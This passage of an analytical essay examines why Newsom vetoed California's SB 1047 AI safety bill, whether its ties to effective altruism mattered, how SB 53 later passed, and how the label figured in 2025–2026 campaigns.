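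Newsom also had to consider the state's budget. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's fortunes had recently helped to turn a large surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor who is active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that so much of the industry opposed. If he believed the warnings that AI companies would leave, he might have vetoed the bill to protect the state's income, even without wanting to favour a donor.

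Newsom's presidential ambitions may have mattered as well. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that a politician thinking of running for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. Stewart was describing Newsom's incentives and did not report anything he had said.

Newsom's treatment of another bill supports these explanations. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he announced his veto of a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union backed that bill, and he had vetoed a similar one the year before, so a bill could fail without its supporters being called doomers. But the industry did not always get its way. Newsom had signed a law that year against "addictive" social media feeds for children, which technology trade groups opposed.

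Pelosi may have had a more personal motive for opposing the bill. Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress, and her daughter Christine was a possible rival. White and Korte report that many people saw Pelosi's statement as an attempt to weaken Wiener. She praised the veto less than an hour after Newsom announced it. Trazzi adds that she had invested in the chipmaker Nvidia and that Newsom's aunt had once been married to her brother-in-law. The family connection proves little, and Pelosi could have opposed the bill because she represented a city with many AI companies. Even if the rivalry motivated her, it would help explain the veto only if Newsom acted on her wishes, and nobody has produced evidence that he did.

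Finally, some people thought it was a bad bill. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the original developer of an open-source model might be liable for harm after somebody else had modified it. Surman also said Mozilla wanted AI regulation. At a party to celebrate the veto, Trazzi met many startup founders who were sincerely worried about open source. He also interviewed Leonard Tang, who argued that the state should regulate the applications people build with AI. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill ignored how people would use a model, which is close to Tang's argument, so at least this part of the message matched what some critics really believed.

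These explanations are compatible, and all of them would have given Newsom reason to veto the bill whoever had written it. The case that the label mattered is weaker. White and Korte's article mentions effective altruism once, when describing an advocacy group that did not sponsor the bill. Two bloggers who had backed the bill and have many readers in the movement also wrote long accounts of the veto, and neither gave the movement's reputation as a cause. One blamed Conway and other rich opponents, who had spent decades building political influence while the AI safety camp was still new to politics. The other thought that Newsom was worried about the industry, had yielded to its lobbying or was thinking of the presidency. The bloggers might have been reluctant to blame their own side, but Politico's reporters had no such reason to hold back, and they reached much the same conclusion.

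Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz who opposed the bill, celebrated the veto in terms of the label, thanking Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". This shows how Andreessen understood the fight, but it is poor evidence of how Newsom understood it, since the governor had just written that the danger was real and that the state must act on it.

### The bill without its ties

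If Wiener had introduced the same text with no link to effective altruism, the companies would still have objected to its liability rules and its effect on open source, and Conway, Pelosi and Li would have had the same reasons to oppose it. The best argument that the label still made the difference is Newsom's remark about the last person on the call. If he was that undecided, a little extra distrust of the people behind the bill might have been enough to tip him, but so might one more or one fewer call from a donor.

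Without the effective altruists who gave SB 1047 its reputation, it is also likely that no bill on catastrophic risk would have reached the governor in 2024. CAIS helped to draft the bill, and the Action Fund lobbied for it. Wiener might have found other help, since he was discussing AI safety by March 2023, six months before he published the intent bill. But the legislature's other AI bills in 2024 suggest what California would have produced without this network. Tony Samp, a lawyer who advises on AI policy, counted 17 that Newsom signed, on subjects such as deepfakes, data transparency and the labelling of AI content. Newsom did sign a narrower bill from Wiener on frontier AI, SB 53, in 2025, but it grew out of the fight over SB 1047.

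## What supporters concluded, and what SB 53 shows

### Whether supporters blamed the label

Few of the bill's supporters seem to have said outright that its links to effective altruism hurt it. The people most likely to say so post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where discussions of the veto were mostly about Newsom, his donors and what to try next.

The closest thing to such a claim came in July 2024, two months before the veto, in *JWS's Quick takes*, a thread that an EA Forum user called JWS started in 2023. JWS called Silicon Valley's turn towards Donald Trump partly "an own goal of the AI Safety movement". JWS wrote that SB 1047 had caused a backlash, and that a movement can't expect to use power successfully if people don't see it as legitimate. This is close to the claim that reputation damaged the bill, but JWS mostly describes the bill damaging the movement's standing.

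Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought JWS was "reading into twitter way too much". Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed and called Twitter a leading indicator of a change that could reshape American politics. JWS accepted that the evidence was noisy, especially for someone who lived outside the Bay Area.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, treated the effective altruism label as irrelevant because he thought the bill's opponents had more political clout. Distrust of the bill's backers could have made Newsom more willing to listen to those opponents, but nobody has shown that it did.

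### Hiding the ties or owning them

One possible lesson is to keep effective altruism out of view. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the essay, they do this partly because they want broader political alliances than anyone attached to "a niche ideology" could build. The essay expresses unease about the trend, but the reasoning is sensible enough, since a union leader or a Republican legislator has little to gain from joining someone else's philosophical movement.

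The rebranding let opponents accuse the movement of being deliberately vague, as well as of having ties to effective altruism. Before the veto, From the New World was already complaining that effective altruists had recast their case in the language of counterterrorism and national security, and that the AI safety movement had become "nebulous on purpose". It quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which said that many people at other groups privately agreed with it but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message".

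Anthropic's experience suggests that people sympathetic to effective altruism also notice when someone plays down ties to it. *anormative's quick takes*, another EA Forum thread, quotes Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, who told Wired in March 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term a bit outdated. Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, and all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. She later told Time that the connection was more like sharing some of a political ideology's views without belonging to the party. One forum user guessed that people had laughed at her earlier answer so much that she could no longer keep giving it.

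Alix Pham drew the opposite lesson in a forum post called "On Owning Our EA Affiliation". In December 2024, *JWS's Shortform* praised Pham for doing the reverse of the many people who were abandoning the movement. It also praised Pham for separating affiliation from identity, so that people can acknowledge a tie without defining themselves by it. JWS admitted to feeling less attached to effective altruism than they had in a long time.

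SB 1047 is a difficult case for Pham's advice. Open Philanthropy had published its grants to CAIS, but this openness did not prevent the attack, and critics used the grant pages as evidence. Concealment probably wouldn't have worked either, because the money was easy to trace. Openness still seems safer because it avoids a second scandal, but there is little reason to think that more of it would have saved the bill.

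### Allies on the left, or a smaller bill

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should now join "a popular front" for a much larger bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Wiblin only posed the question, but Alexander was readier to say yes. He said he would previously have assumed the left wanted nothing to do with people like him.

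Alexander had changed his mind because two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, covered the bill more fairly than he expected. Socialists had long accused AI safety advocates of exaggerating the technology's power in order to help companies sell it. Alexander thought the fight over SB 1047 had weakened this suspicion by showing that the advocates would oppose large technology companies. He also pointed out that Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, is an effective altruist, which makes the article weaker evidence that socialists were becoming less hostile, although Jacobin chose to publish it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* later made the related criticism that a technical community preoccupied with existential risk had raised the alarm "before building a broadly-appealing coalition".

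A wider coalition might make the effective altruism label harder to apply, since few people would believe that a bill from the state's unions was an effective altruist project. But unions had already backed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. The sponsors' statement, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, names the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's backers. Supporters of the bill could reply that the unions joined late and had not shaped the text, and that Newsom might have found it harder to veto a bill they had helped to write.

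Dean Ball, who had attacked the bill's backers that summer, objected to the popular front for another reason. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, is much friendlier to the AI safety movement than the earlier essay. Ball calls the movement a community of people who are generally "pro-science, techno-optimist" and sceptical of heavy state intervention, and says they saw the future coming before many others, including him. He argues that an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation would turn the movement into "just another generic left-wing cause". He thinks the alliance would probably also lead to rules on every use of AI, with businesses filing paperwork whenever they tried something new.

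Ball proposed splitting SB 1047 into pieces instead. He argued that the bill had tried to do too much at once, and that the public debate had barely touched some of it, such as the requirement that data centres check their customers' identities. He suggested separate efforts on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and bet that if the community worked seriously on any one of them, "something sensible would emerge". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, also advised supporters to tailor their next attempts to what the fight had revealed, including the divisions among people who work on AI.

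Alexander answered that SB 1047 was already the compromise, since Wiener had weakened it repeatedly and the large companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting ruin. He wanted Ball to name the opponents who would drop their opposition if the bill were slightly weaker. As evidence that the predictions of ruin were insincere, he noted that four large AI-related stocks rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. A betting market had given the bill a 33% chance the day before, so if investors had expected it to wreck the industry, the veto should have raised those stocks noticeably. The test reveals little about small startups, and even a bad law might not have moved the share prices of the few huge companies it covered. Still, it supports Alexander's point that small changes would never have satisfied some opponents.

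### An investor's advice to the bill's opponents

One judgment on the effective altruism label came from an opponent of SB 1047. Air Street, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* while the bill was still in the legislature and looked likely to pass. Air Street blamed the bill's opponents, who it said had spent their time on X, even though the people who write AI laws are not there, and had relied on "loser arguments".

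Attacking people's motives was one of these. Air Street wrote that it brings "likes and retweets", but that a policymaker who favours regulation will not enjoy hearing that allies have duped them, and will probably take the speaker for a conspiracy theorist. Air Street was mainly discussing the charge that big technology companies were using safety rules to shut out competitors. Those companies had not lobbied for SB 1047, so an opponent who wanted to question its origins would have to explain effective altruism and online rationalism to regulators, which Air Street doubted would work.

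Air Street also thought the safety groups had a good reputation among policymakers. They had neutral names and research papers, and eminent scientists agreed with them. It told its own side to stop discussing the groups' motives, answer their best arguments, and show how a particular founder's work would become harder. It cited the French AI company Mistral, which had hired a former digital minister and won changes to the European Union's AI Act by campaigning on competitiveness.

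This is one firm's opinion, not a survey of legislators, and an investor who dislikes crude arguments may underrate how well they work. But Air Street wanted the bill to fail and had reason to recommend whatever would defeat it, so its low opinion of the label as a tactic is more credible than the same opinion from a supporter. In the final stage of the campaign, members of Congress and well-connected lobbyists talked to the governor about innovation, which was closer to Air Street's advice than to the quarrel on X.

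### How SB 53 differed

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, which began with two parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. He added transparency rules that summer. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
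| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| Liability | Damages and fines tied to training cost if a developer failed to take reasonable care and harm followed | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules; no new liability for harm |
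| Expert advice | None commissioned by the governor | A report from a group Newsom had set up |
| Companies | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed; Anthropic became broadly favourable after amendments | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI and Meta were less hostile; some trade groups opposed |
| Federal politics | Biden's White House had its own AI order | Trump had revoked that order, and Congress had considered blocking state AI laws |

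People with ties to effective altruism still backed SB 53. Nick Beckstead co-founded the Secure AI Project, which replaced CAIS's lobbying arm as a co-sponsor. He had worked at Open Philanthropy and then run the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried gave money to reduce existential risks. Beckstead resigned from the fund when FTX collapsed. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the CAIS Action Fund, was now Encode's general counsel. Anthropic, whose founders' links to the movement Time described at length, endorsed SB 53 more prominently than any other company.

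Opponents who wanted to tie SB 53 to Bankman-Fried therefore had better material than in 2024, but few seem to have used it. OpenAI did look into who was behind its critics, but it was looking for links to Elon Musk. During its lawsuit with Musk, it subpoenaed Encode about possible links to him, and Calvin said that October that the company had also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 shows that a bill with ties of this kind could become law, but not how much the ties hurt SB 1047, because nearly everything else had changed too. The liability rules that had most alarmed developers were gone. Li and her colleagues had delivered their report in June 2025, and it recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, so Newsom could present the bill as the work of his own experts. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to drop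 a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a Democratic governor with national ambitions had more to gain from acting where the federal government would not. The ties had also changed, because CAIS, which critics had spent a summer attacking, was no longer a sponsor, and most legislators had probably never heard of its replacement.

The bills' contents look like the most likely reason for their different results, though neither bill was tried with the other's sponsors, which would have been a useful test. Ball, who had by then worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, praised the drafters of SB 53 for their restraint. The bill's passage partly answers Alexander's challenge, since some opponents did accept a smaller bill, although it had to be much smaller. Wiener has not given up on the provisions that were left out. After his election to Congress in November 2026, he told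 MIT Technology Review that he wanted federal rules on testing and auditing and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

### The label in later campaigns

Opponents of AI regulation still use the label, though in the largest election fights the argument has been more about companies' money. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, for example, attacks Humans First, a campaign that seeks conservative support for AI safety rules, as part of an "Effective Altruism (EA)-funded machine". It warns conservatives that effective altruism's own institutions would write and enforce the standards, which repeats Ball's complaint about a small circle of drafters to a new audience. It also treats the kind of wider coalition that supporters were advised to build as fake grassroots support.

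In New York, the target was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who wrote an AI safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, after amendments, in December 2025. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported that Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent $7.6 million against Bores's campaign for Congress. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million. With that much advertising on both sides, the result could not have shown how the effective altruist label affected the vote.

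Wiener's race for Pelosi's old seat was similar. The title of Pho (2026), *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, might have sounded like an accusation two years earlier. Zhou (2026), *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported that Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic, put another $3 million into supporting him in October. His opponents criticised the money. Newsroom America reported Wiener's reply that the group supported him because he had been the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. He won, as The Information reported in *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. San Francisco's voters evidently did not hold his record on AI against him, but he was also a well-known Democrat with a long record on housing, and his opponents'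 objection concerned an AI company's influence.

No published survey seems to have asked California's voters or legislators what they think of effective altruism, or whether a link to it would put them off a bill. The evidence is mostly the impressions of people who follow the subject closely. Time called the label a "lightning rod", and JWS wrote in late 2024 that effective altruists on X were under attack from all directions. One reader of Alexander's account of the veto at Astral Codex Ten commented that it made them "think less of EAs" and left them more inclined to see Bankman-Fried as a typical one. The reader complained that Alexander had left out the objections of Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun.
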